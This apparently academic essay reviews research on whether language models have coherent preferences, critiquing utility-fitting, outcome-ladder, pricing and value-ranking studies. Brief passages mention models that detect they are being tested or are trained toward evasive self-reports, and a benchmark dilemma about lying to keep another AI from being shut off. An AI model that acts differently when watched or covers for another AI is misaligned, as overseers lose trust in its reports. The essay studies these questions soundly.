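Researchers often summarise a model's choices as a utility function, which can make the choices look more like the product of a single set of values than they are. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that such representations are easy to produce, citing a 2014 paper by the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs that says a utility function can be fitted to any set of choices. The simplest way is to give a score of 1 to whatever the chooser picks each time and 0 to whatever it leaves, so that any behaviour maximises utility. This method treats an option as new each time it is offered, as Sen's guest does with the last apple, but it doesn't require a reason such as politeness.

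A good fit is harder to get if each option must keep the same score in every comparison. Someone who flips a coin for each pair among three options still has a 75% chance of producing a consistent ranking, since only two of the eight possible results are cycles. For n options the chance is n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2), which is about 12% for five options and one in ten million for ten. So if a model's choices among hundreds of outcomes fit a single scale well, the model is almost certainly not choosing at random.

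A model that ranks options consistently could still be following a rule that has nothing to do with the outcomes. Always picking the option with more letters would produce a consistent ranking, apart from ties, and so would always picking the one with more cheerful words. Ajayi and colleagues instead test whether preferences extend to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. The letter-counting rule would fail this test if the description of the improved A had fewer letters than the description of B. The cheerful-words rule might well pass, because better outcomes tend to have more cheerful descriptions.

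Decision theory has an older version of this dispute. Representation theorems show that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, given suitable probabilities and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems cannot explain what degrees of belief and utilities are. A person may choose as if she had certain utilities without having any state that corresponds to them.

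The AI researcher Daniel Paleka, quoted by Nottingham in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, calls a preference strong if it persists across reasonable variations in context, wording and framing. A weak preference is only an average tendency over many trials, and it can flip when the conditions change. Suppose a model picks a poem over a spreadsheet in 70% of trials, spread evenly over fifty phrasings of the question. It may have picked the poem about 70% of the time in every phrasing, which would be a strong preference with some noise. Or it may have picked the poem every time in thirty-five phrasings and never in the other fifteen, which would be a weak preference. Both cases give the same average, so a researcher has to report the results for each phrasing to show whether a fitted preference is strong or weak.

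Nottingham concludes that utility functions are unhelpful for thinking about language models, partly because a model's output is somewhat random even when the prompt stays the same, and suggests thinking of a model as moving from state to state with certain probabilities. Randomness alone is a weak objection, since random utility models were built for choosers who vary. The flips are a bigger problem for utility functions, because a single score for the poem cannot predict them.

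### The best explanation of everything a system does

Interpretationists consider a system's behaviour as a whole. Daniel Dennett, the best known of them, used the example of a chess computer. Nobody can follow all its calculations, but an opponent can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett held that if we can reliably predict a system this way, there is no deeper fact about whether it "really" has beliefs and desires.

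In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define a system as having beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They apply this definition to how language models use names. A language model can apparently make up a new name and use it to refer to something new, whereas a photocopier can pass on only the names that people have already given to things. This ability is much easier to explain if models have intentions than if they merely transmit human text. The definition requires neither consciousness nor intelligence, and they stress that very simple creatures could meet it.

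Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have since used interpretationism to ask what ChatGPT wants. This is difficult partly because several answers fit its behavior. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that people ask questions because they want to know something and believe the hearer may be able to tell them. A chatbot's reply might similarly come from a desire to help the user, or from a desire to write whatever a helpful assistant would be expected to write. Both hypotheses predict the same words in most conversations, but they predict different replies when the most helpful reply would look out of character, or when nobody could tell from the text whether the model had done its best.

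For this reason, an interpretationist should give a lot of weight to the finding in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* that models did not do better work for outcomes they had said they preferred, because a desire that shows up only when someone asks about it explains very little. It would count as evidence of a desire if a single hypothesis about what a model wants predicted its choices, advice and effort together, and predicted them better than the hypothesis that it writes what readers expect.

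In 1981, Ned Block described an apparent counterexample to this view, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length and looks up the right one. Beliefs and desires would explain its conversation as easily as they explain a person's, yet many philosophers think the machine would have neither. *Desire homuncularism* also ties having a mind to how a system is put together, and argues that the parts of a genuine mind must make up its goals and not merely serve them. A typical company's employees merely serve its goals, since it still pursues profit after replacing one of them. The members of a volunteer club help make up its goals, which shift when the membership changes.

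### An inner state that evaluates the options

Representational accounts require inner representations, which Block's machine lacks. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find that nearly every theory of desire combines such representations with dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions for having representations, but consider the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive.

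Gilg and colleagues, who include the philosopher Patrick Butlin, spell out what a researcher would have to find. An evaluative representation is a state that registers how favourable something is to the model in its current context, and not merely what the thing is like. To represent an ice cream as cold is to describe it, and to represent it as good is to evaluate it. They set three conditions:

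- The state predicts what the model prefers across different tasks and contexts.
- It changes when the model's evaluation of a task changes, even though the task is the same. A state that only registered the topic of the task would fail here.
- Changing the state from outside changes what the model chooses.

Their "preference vector", a direction in a network's internal activity, met all three conditions in one model, but the model's preference could still be no more than an association. Researchers find such a state by looking for whatever predicts the model's choices, so if an association produced those choices, they may have found only the mechanism behind it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues more generally that tools for looking inside a network cannot identify a belief or a desire without evidence from behaviour. A state found in one task would be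 better evidence of a preference if it also predicted the model's behaviour in very different tasks.

In a paper listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Butlin also argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for results, so the system can learn to produce an output because of what it leads to. Supervised learning corrects each output against an example. Training on text prediction is much like supervised learning, so by this standard a base model would have no goals of its own, while post-training with reinforcement learning might produce some. A preference that appeared only then would be a better candidate for a genuine preference than one already present in the base model.

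### The preferences of a character

In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. They gave the example of twenty questions, where a person picks an object before the first question but a model may not have picked one. If the user regenerates the model's final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. A model that says it would rather write poetry than code may likewise be filling in a detail about the character it is playing on the spot. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) similarly treats what chatbots say as a kind of fiction.

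This account suggests two experiments. The first is to sample a model's answer to the same question many times, to see whether the preference was settled before the model stated it. The second is to change the character the model plays without changing the network. If the preference changes too, as it did when Gilg and colleagues prompted a model to be evil, it belonged to the character.

One reply is that the preferences of a stable character may be all there is to find. An actor who plays a miser may be generous offstage, so it makes sense to ask what he is really like. It isn't clear that a language model has preferences apart from those of the characters it plays. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences underlying all the personas they tested and found no clear sign of one. If the Assistant turned down the same kinds of request in millions of conversations, even when this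 made its users unhappy, it would add little to say that the preference was only the Assistant's. However, this reply depends on the character being stable, and users can often talk a model out of character.

Testing whether a model's preferences are coherent also depends on how many minds are associated with the model. Butlin and Pierre Beckmann defend three candidates for such a mind: roughly, the model as it runs in a single conversation, a persona within a single conversation, and a persona that recurs across many. Preference experiments commonly put each question in a new conversation and pool the answers. If each conversation had its own mind, a model that chose A in one and B in the next would be no more inconsistent than two people who disagreed. A fair test of coherence would then have to put all the questions in one conversation, where the model's earlier answers are part of its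 input and may simply lead it to give matching ones.

### The gaming problem

When Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, crabs in a less desirable type of shell were more likely to leave. The crabs seemed to weigh the shock against the value of the shell, which many researchers regard as evidence of pain, since a simple reflex would not depend on the shell. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews warn that behaviour like this is much weaker evidence in a language model. Unlike a crab, a model has learned from countless descriptions of people who avoid pain, put up with it for something they want, and complain about it, so it can produce the expected behaviour whether or not it feels pain. They call this the gaming problem, though the model need not intend to fool anyone.

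Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crab would make this trade-off with a probability of 80% if it felt pain and 10% if it did not. Someone who was 50% confident that the crab feels pain should be 89% confident after seeing it make the trade-off. For a model, the probabilities might be 80% and 70%, because imitation alone would usually produce the same behaviour. The same observation would then raise confidence only from 50% to 53%.

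Asking the model does not help. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) acknowledge that preference tests assume models are inclined to report their internal states accurately, and that this is contested. Training may encourage evasive answers, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. A model may also tailor its answers to what the user seems to want. To guard against such tailoring, Tagliabue and Dung gave no hint of what the user hoped the model would prefer. This precaution is sensible, but it does not solve the gaming problem, because a model can write what a curious or kind character would do without any information about the user.

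Imitation is a less serious problem for preferences than for feelings. Someone who imitates an honest person so thoroughly that she tells the truth even when lying would benefit her and nobody is watching has become honest for most purposes. But imitating someone in pain, however thoroughly, does not cause pain. So if a model imitates a preference in every kind of behaviour, an interpretationist will say that it has the preference. However, the model may imitate only the behaviour that people usually write about. Stories often describe characters who choose mercy over truth, but they rarely describe how a preference for mercy would affect the number of errors in a translation. Such an effect would therefore be harder to attribute to imitation.

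### Whether a preference is felt, and whether it matters

A chess computer may prefer winning in Dennett's sense, but few people think it feels bad when it loses. Butlin defines sentience in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. He starts from the idea that these experiences represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. Gilg and colleagues note that some theories treat evaluative representations as necessary for such experiences but not sufficient. Finding such a representation in a model would remove an obstacle to the view that the model has feelings, but it would not show that anything in the model is conscious.

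Butlin thinks sentience is arguably enough for a being to matter morally, and may also be required. Not everyone accepts that it is required. According to desire satisfaction theories of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and it is not obvious that wanting requires consciousness. Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue on similar grounds that some language agents, which are systems that use a language model to pursue tasks, may already have wellbeing. Butlin considers the objection that such systems may not be agents at all because they choose what to do by querying a language model. According to teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, he concludes that many of them are agents.

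Desire theories also have a problem with compulsions. Someone who compulsively washes her hands fifty times a day does what she is driven to do each time, but her life is no better for it. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains that many desire theorists therefore count only "genuine" desires. If genuine desires had to involve conscious experience, then on these theories systems without it could have no welfare. This sense of "genuine" is stricter than the working sense used for preferences here, which a compulsion to wash can meet, since it can persist however the choice is worded, outweigh serious drawbacks and shape a whole day's behaviour.

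Gilg and colleagues suggest that an entity seems to need broadly consistent preferences for its life to go well or badly, which would make personas better candidates than models. But suffering may not require consistency, since a newborn baby can be in pain long before it has a stable ranking of outcomes. If a model failed every test of coherence, researchers would have good reason to doubt its stated preferences but would learn very little about whether it could suffer.

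## Forced choices between described outcomes

Coherence tests require many comparable choices, and the easiest way to collect them is to describe two outcomes and ask a language model which it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this on a large scale and concluded that language models have value systems that become more coherent as the models become more capable. The models only compared descriptions, so most of this evidence consists of abstract statements, and Mazeika and colleagues themselves call it stated preference.

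### From pairs of outcomes to utilities

The experiment used about 500 short descriptions (Ajayi and colleagues, who reused them, count 510), such as "You receive a kayak", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". In each prompt, the researchers presented two of them as observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1 and put the options in both orders. If a model picks the kayak in 14 of 20 answers, it counts as preferring it with a probability of 70%.

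Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked about only some of the pairs. They started with a random selection and fitted initial utilities to the answers. They then asked mostly about pairs whose outcomes had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, because these answers would be the most informative.

The utilities come from Thurstone's random utility model, but each outcome has its own amount of noise. Outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

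P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, this falls to 59%.

Mazeika and colleagues then checked how well the fitted utilities predicted comparisons they had left out of the fitting. They also drew random groups of three outcomes and estimated how often the choices formed a cycle.

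### What changed with scale

The researchers tested 23 models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured the models' capability by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. More capable models had stronger preferences, and their utilities predicted the left-out choices better. In the largest models, cycles appeared in fewer than 1% of the groups, compared with 25% for random choices.

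More capable models were also more consistent about risk. The utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average utility of its possible results. In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities apply beyond the A-or-B format, although the choices were still hypothetical.

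These results rule out random answers, but they are weaker evidence against learned associations. Almost everything people have written about asteroid impacts treats them as worse than kayaks, so a model could rank these outcomes consistently just by learning how people write about them. The utilities of different models also became more similar as capability rose, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their training text overlaps. They argue that a coherent set of utilities is more than a collection of biases because it can guide decisions. This distinction is reasonable but depends on whether the utilities guide decisions outside the questionnaire.

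Another experiment in the same paper shows that the method can't distinguish a model's own preferences from those of a character it plays. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. These results are plausible for the politicians, but they aren't evidence that Llama holds all of these views. A model's ability to work out what a character would choose could also produce a sensible set of utilities for the default assistant.

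### The value of a life in different countries

The best-known finding concerns the lives of people from different countries. Mazeika and colleagues offered outcomes that varied in both the country and the number of lives, and fitted a curve for each country X:

U(N lives in X) = a × ln(N) + b

Each country has its own values of a and b, where a measures how strongly the model responds to the number of lives. A researcher can use the curves for two countries to calculate how many lives in one have the same utility as one life in the other. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The model also valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In a similar calculation for religion, about ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist life.

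A model described as "willing to trade ten lives for one" may have only a weak preference. Suppose that a is 0.1 for both countries. Saving ten times as many people then adds only 0.1 × ln(10) = 0.23 to the utility. If saving one Japanese person scores 0.23 higher than saving one American, the exchange rate is ten to one. But if the standard deviations are 1, the model would choose the Japanese person over the American only 56% of the time, the same rate at which it would choose ten Americans over one. So a high exchange rate can mean that nationality strongly affects the model's choices, or that the number of lives barely does. The choice probabilities behind the ratio are needed to distinguish these two problems.

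The wording of the question also makes the answers harder to interpret. An "observation" that someone in Japan was saved doesn't imply that the person in the other option died, so a model might treat the options as two pieces of news and choose the more surprising or welcome one. When a critic reworded the question to make it clearer that the model had to choose between the outcomes, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. One of the original researchers has also said that the exchange rates move much closer to one when models reason before they answer.

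Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the prompt altered the utilities they measured. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the questions, replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue, and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from these versions correlated strongly. But a correlation across such varied outcomes depends mostly on the easy comparisons. A model that always ranks an asteroid impact near the bottom and a large gift of money near the top will show a high correlation even if its choices between Japanese and American lives change with every rewording.

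### Position bias and indifference

Suppose a model answers "A" to every question. If a researcher always lists a kayak as option A, the model appears to have a very strong preference for kayaks. If the researcher asks in both orders and averages the results, the model picks the kayak exactly half the time and appears to be indifferent, though it may never have compared the outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that position bias usually means indifference, because a model with no preference still has to give an answer. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and it chose the car over $1,000. So the model was comparing the options, and it answered "A" regardless of order only when they were close in value. The researchers also found that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit much better.

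The better fit doesn't tell us much, because utilities that depend only on the outcome cannot account for any effect of position, whatever causes it. The example with the car is better evidence, but it also fits another explanation, that the first option gets a fixed bonus. Suppose this bonus is 3 on the logit scale, where a gap of 1 between scores normally gives the better option a 73% chance:

| Advantage of the better option | Chosen when listed first | Chosen when listed second | Average | Without the bonus |
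|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 73% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 88% | 94% | 99% |

A model like this would also choose "A" when the options were close and follow its preference when one was much better. But averaging the two orders would make a moderate preference look like near-indifference. An average close to 50% can therefore mean that a model is indifferent, is following a rule about position, or has a preference too weak to overcome its position bias. Researchers can narrow this down by reporting the two orders separately and by making one option gradually better, as in the car example.

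### Answers that change with the format

Irrelevant features other than position can also affect an answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, studied whether surveys can measure how well five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, match the values of different cultures. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That threshold is fairly low, since country averages usually differ less than individuals do. Still, if the order of the scale matters this much, a survey could easily place a model in the wrong culture.

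In a less direct test, the models judged job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Khan and colleagues used 100 pairs of letters for each of six such contrasts and varied the format in four ways:

| Change in format | Contrasts with a significant shift (of six) |
|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 3 |
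| A scale with four, five or six points | 5 |
| Answering as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 3 |

Not every change had an effect. The models' ratings for power distance, which concerns attitudes to hierarchy, shifted significantly only with the length of the scale. Some of the changes arguably should affect the answer, since a job applicant and a hiring manager could reasonably disagree about a letter, and people often judge things differently after having to explain themselves. Reversing the answer scale is a cleaner test because it gives the model no reason to change its judgment.

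Khan and colleagues also repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o, using the same eleven countries. On a four-point scale that required a preference, the model favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison.

This shows that GPT-4o avoids asserting the ranking when it can, but the ranking may still mean something. Post-training very likely teaches models to say that all lives are equal, and a person with an unconscious bias might choose the middle option too. If GPT-4o had broken ties by position, averaging over both orders would have produced an even split, so something about the countries must have influenced its forced choices. That could be a real but weak preference, or it could be an association, for example between poorer countries and appeals to save lives, that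 matters only when the model has nothing else to go on. To find out which, researchers would have to look for the same ranking in behaviour where no one asks the model to compare countries.

The format also matters for choices between tasks. In a small experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs drawn from twelve tasks, including writing a poem, designing a water filter, helping to create a lethal virus and doing nothing. They did not have to carry out the tasks. The experimenter fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices and set the score for doing nothing to zero. For both models, the same tasks had positive scores and the same tasks had negative scores whether the model answered freely or had to return one of the two options in a fixed format. But the size of the scores differed substantially between formats, sometimes by more than chance could explain, partly because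 the models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could answer freely.

The agreement on the signs is less impressive than it sounds, because ten of the twelve tasks were the five that Claude Opus 4 had liked most and the five it had liked least in earlier tests by Anthropic. Almost any assistant would prefer writing a poem to helping cause a pandemic. The experiment also offered sequences of two tasks, whose scores were roughly the sums of the scores for the separate tasks. One odd exception was that Haiku rated doing nothing below many individual tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. If two tasks are each better than nothing, doing both should normally be better than nothing too, unless the extra work is itself undesirable.

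### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

To build their test of improved outcomes, Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the original list and had Claude Opus 4.6 identify a property that made each one more or less desirable. The model then wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, forming a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. In a ladder about owning a generator, for example, the generator might range from very poor to excellent. The researchers left out outcomes with no clear direction, such as a change in the number of people who follow a particular religion. They then removed ladders that failed checks by GPT-5.5, which left 100 of the 146.

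They compared each of the seven steps in a ladder with the same 30 statements from outside it. They ran 20 trials per pair, ten in each order, at temperature 0. This produced a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and comparison statement. If a model prefers better versions, its win rate should never fall from one step to the next. A curve of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth value were 48%, because that is lower than the fourth. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produced 3,000 curves.

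The researchers tested ten models, six of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 16 configurations. Models chose the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97% of the time when asked to compare them directly. But on average only 59.5% of the curves never fell as the outcome improved, ranging from 10.1% for a base model to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Models could usually recognise the better version of an outcome, but often did not choose it more frequently than the worse version when the alternative was something else.

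The language models responded to the improvements, though not in a perfectly orderly way, so the failures were not due to random answers. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted choices from the step on the ladder and the comparison statement, and tested it on choices they had not used to fit it. For 95.1% of the combinations of ladder and configuration, its predictions were significantly better than when they shuffled the steps.

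Reasoning increased the share of curves that passed in five of the six models that the researchers tested both ways:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Larger size did not help in the same way. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make the small models more coherent, but they did not test this.

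The findings on size don't directly contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, who included much weaker models and tested a fixed list of outcomes. A model can learn to rank 500 sentences consistently without extending the ranking reliably to new ones.

Coherence was lowest on personal freedom and religion. Without reasoning, only 38% of the curves for personal freedom and 40% of those for religion passed, compared with 68% for outcomes about life and species. With reasoning, the figures rose to 39%, 43% and 89%. Ajayi and colleagues think this may be because people disagree about religion and freedom in the training text, and models reproduce the contradictions. If so, the models' choices reflect learned associations, and different wordings bring out different sides of the argument.

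However, only one ladder was about religion and three were about personal freedom, compared with 29 about American politics. A single badly worded step in the religion ladder could affect all 30 of its curves. American politics also involves a lot of disagreement, so comparing contested and uncontested policies there would be a better test of this explanation.

### How much a falling curve shows

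A model that ignores the ladder can still satisfy the rule that a curve must never fall, because a flat curve passes. A model that always chose the comparison statement would pass on every curve, with a win rate of zero at every step. A model with complete position bias, which always answered "A", would also pass on every curve, because averaging over both orders would give it a win rate of 50% at every step.

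This problem appears in the results. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, but its average win rate hardly changed from the lowest step to the highest. Only 58.0% of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend, the smallest share of any configuration, so at least 22% must have passed without one. For GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, only 25.3% of curves passed, but 86.1% had a significant upward trend. Nano may have responded more to the improvements than Opus did, but less regularly.

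A flat curve can reflect coherent preferences. Someone might rather save a child's life than own any generator, however good. But those comparisons can't show whether she cares about the quality of generators, so it would be better to exclude them or choose closer alternatives.

The rule is also very strict about small dips. With 20 trials, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points if the trials are independent, so a drop of 2 or even 10 points could easily be chance. Sampling at a temperature of 0 reduces this problem but may not eliminate it, because hosted models do not always return identical answers. If each of a curve's six steps had an independent 8% chance of a fall, only about 61% of curves would pass, so an average pass rate of 59.5% could reflect fairly infrequent reversals. The best-fitting curve that moved in only one direction explained 93% of the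 variation on average, which also suggests that many of the dips were small.

This makes the contrast between 97% and 59.5% somewhat misleading, since the first figure counts single comparisons and the second counts whole curves. If direct comparisons are also judged all-or-nothing, a model got every comparison within a ladder right in only 817 of 1,500 cases, or 54%. This standard is harder to meet, because it requires 42 correct answers, while a curve only has to avoid falling at any of its six steps. Models are probably less orderly when they compare ladders with outside statements, but by less than 97% and 59.5% suggest.

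The lowest pass rate, 10.1% for the base model GLM-4.5 Base, may come from a stricter test than the others. This model can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers read off the probabilities it assigned to the two answers instead of sampling. If they used these probabilities directly, exact ties would almost never occur, and a curve would fail if it fell by even a thousandth. For the other models, win rates came in steps of 5 points and ties counted as passes. Seven different numbers in random order would come out in ascending order only once in 5,040 times, so 10.1% may still reflect quite a lot of order. Ajayi and colleagues describe the base model's trend as running in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with the significant upward trend they report in 87.4% of its curves. Without the base model, the average pass rate is 62.8%.

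The ladders themselves may also be flawed. GPT-5.5 checked, among other things, whether each step changed only the intended property. Only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept inconclusive ladders if they passed the other checks, so some reversals may be reasonable reactions to unintended changes. They could address most of these problems by counting only falls larger than chance would explain, reporting flat curves separately, and having people check the ladders.

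### Two ways to ask for a price

A stronger test of a single utility scale is to elicit the same preference in two ways. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) did this with prices for flights, apartments and hotels. The models answered on behalf of a user whose priorities the prompt described, so the results concern the models' judgments about someone else's preferences. But any method that turns a model's answers into a single scale also assumes that different questions about the same options will give compatible answers.

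Each model estimated the most the user would pay for an item. Given two items with prices, it also estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $150 for a basic hotel room and $500 for a better one. If the rooms cost $100 and $550, the basic room is worth $50 more than its price and the better room $50 less, so the better room's price would have to fall by $100 to make the offers equally attractive. If the model instead estimates that the price would have to fall by $250, its estimates imply different values for the rooms.

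The researchers asked six models 300 questions, 15 times each, and looked for the dollar values that best fitted each model's average answers. They divided the questions into nine groups by type of item and user. For five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, no set of values fitted the answers in any group to within sampling error. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the same was true of four groups.

The typical error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19–45% for hotels. Many of the inconsistencies for flights and apartments may be too small to matter in practice. The hotel questions were rather extreme, since any room could have a rating from half a star to five stars and a price from $100 to $1,000. They were also structured differently, so the larger error doesn't show that models are worse at judging hotels.

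Depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2–13% of comparisons, so the kind of question asked could change a decision. This resembles the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so it isn't known whether the models are less consistent than the users they stand in for.

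Splitting a comparison into smaller steps also caused errors. The researchers gradually changed the size of an apartment or the length of a flight, asked about each small change, and added up the answers. In all six models, the total was further from the direct answer with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gap grew from 8% of the price with 2 steps to 36% with 16. The test used only four sequences. Rounding may also explain some of the gap, since errors add up when a model rounds each answer.

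Prices may also give the model information about the rooms. When the model values a single room, it sees only the description, but when it compares offers, it also sees each room's price. A price of $1,000 could suggest that the room has qualities the description leaves out. The model would then be making different assumptions about the room in each question, and its answers could disagree even if the preferences it attributed to the user were stable. A researcher could check this by telling the model in both questions that the price was set at random.

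## Value rankings compared with choices in dilemmas

Most studies of the gap between what language models say and what they choose compare two rankings of values. Researchers obtain one ranking from abstract questions, such as whether privacy matters more than justice, and the other from the model's choices in written dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings is often low. Researchers usually take this to mean that models do not act on their stated values, but the questions, the dilemmas or the scoring can also lower the correlation.

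### How two rankings are compared

Chiu and colleagues took their sixteen values from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. For the abstract ranking, they asked about every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings, for 1,200 questions in total. They built the dilemmas from 1,040 yes-or-no questions about AI risk, such as whether the model would lie about another AI's intentions to keep that AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten detailed dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and the researchers used 3,000 of them.

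Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values that support each action. When a model picks an action, each value that supports it gets a win, and each value that supports the other action gets a loss. In the medicine dilemma, if a model reports the fraud, truthfulness gets a win, and collaboration and protection each get a loss. The values are then ranked by Elo ratings calculated from these wins and losses.

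The researchers then calculate Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n values without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a value's two ranks. Suppose that a model's choices put truthfulness first, followed by privacy, care and creativity. In the abstract questions, it clearly puts truthfulness first and creativity last, but it hardly distinguishes between privacy and care. If it has to choose and picks care slightly more often, the ranks are:

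| Value | Rank in dilemmas | Rank in abstract questions | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Privacy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Care | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Creativity | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8. If the model had leaned towards privacy by the same tiny margin, the correlation would have been 1. Treating the two values as tied, with a rank of 2.5 each, would make it about 0.95.

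A single swap matters much less in a longer ranking. With sixteen values, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation only to 0.997, so near-ties would have to be common to lower it much. Even privacy's jump from 14th to 1st would lower it only to 0.73 if the other fifteen values kept their order. Chiu and colleagues found correlations of −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so many other values must also have moved.

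Chiu and colleagues found no clear relationship between the models' stated values and their choices. The negative correlations don't show that the models choose against their stated values, because two unrelated rankings of sixteen values would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.318 nearly a quarter of the time. The lack of a clear relationship is unlikely to be due to the models misunderstanding the value names, since the abstract rankings hardly changed when the researchers added a definition of each value.

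Chiu and colleagues consider the dilemmas more reliable because the models' priorities were more consistent there. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude scored 0.762 in the dilemmas and 0.550 in the abstract questions, and GPT-4o scored 0.692 and 0.629. But the dilemma scores measure agreement across five settings, while the scores for the abstract questions measure agreement across five wordings. One wording asks which value the model acts on "in practice" and another asks which is more important, so a model could reasonably answer them differently.

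### Letting a model answer "it depends"

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether forced choices hid near-ties. They gave 24 models the same values and dilemmas under three conditions, allowing neutral answers ("equal" or "it depends") to neither the abstract questions nor the dilemmas, to the abstract questions only, or to both. GPT-4o-mini classified the replies. The researchers then dropped all neutral answers and built the rankings from the rest.

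| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings | Does it rise with capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | No (−0.20) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | Yes (0.58) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | No (−0.04) |

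The last column uses the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Only 0.58 is statistically significant.

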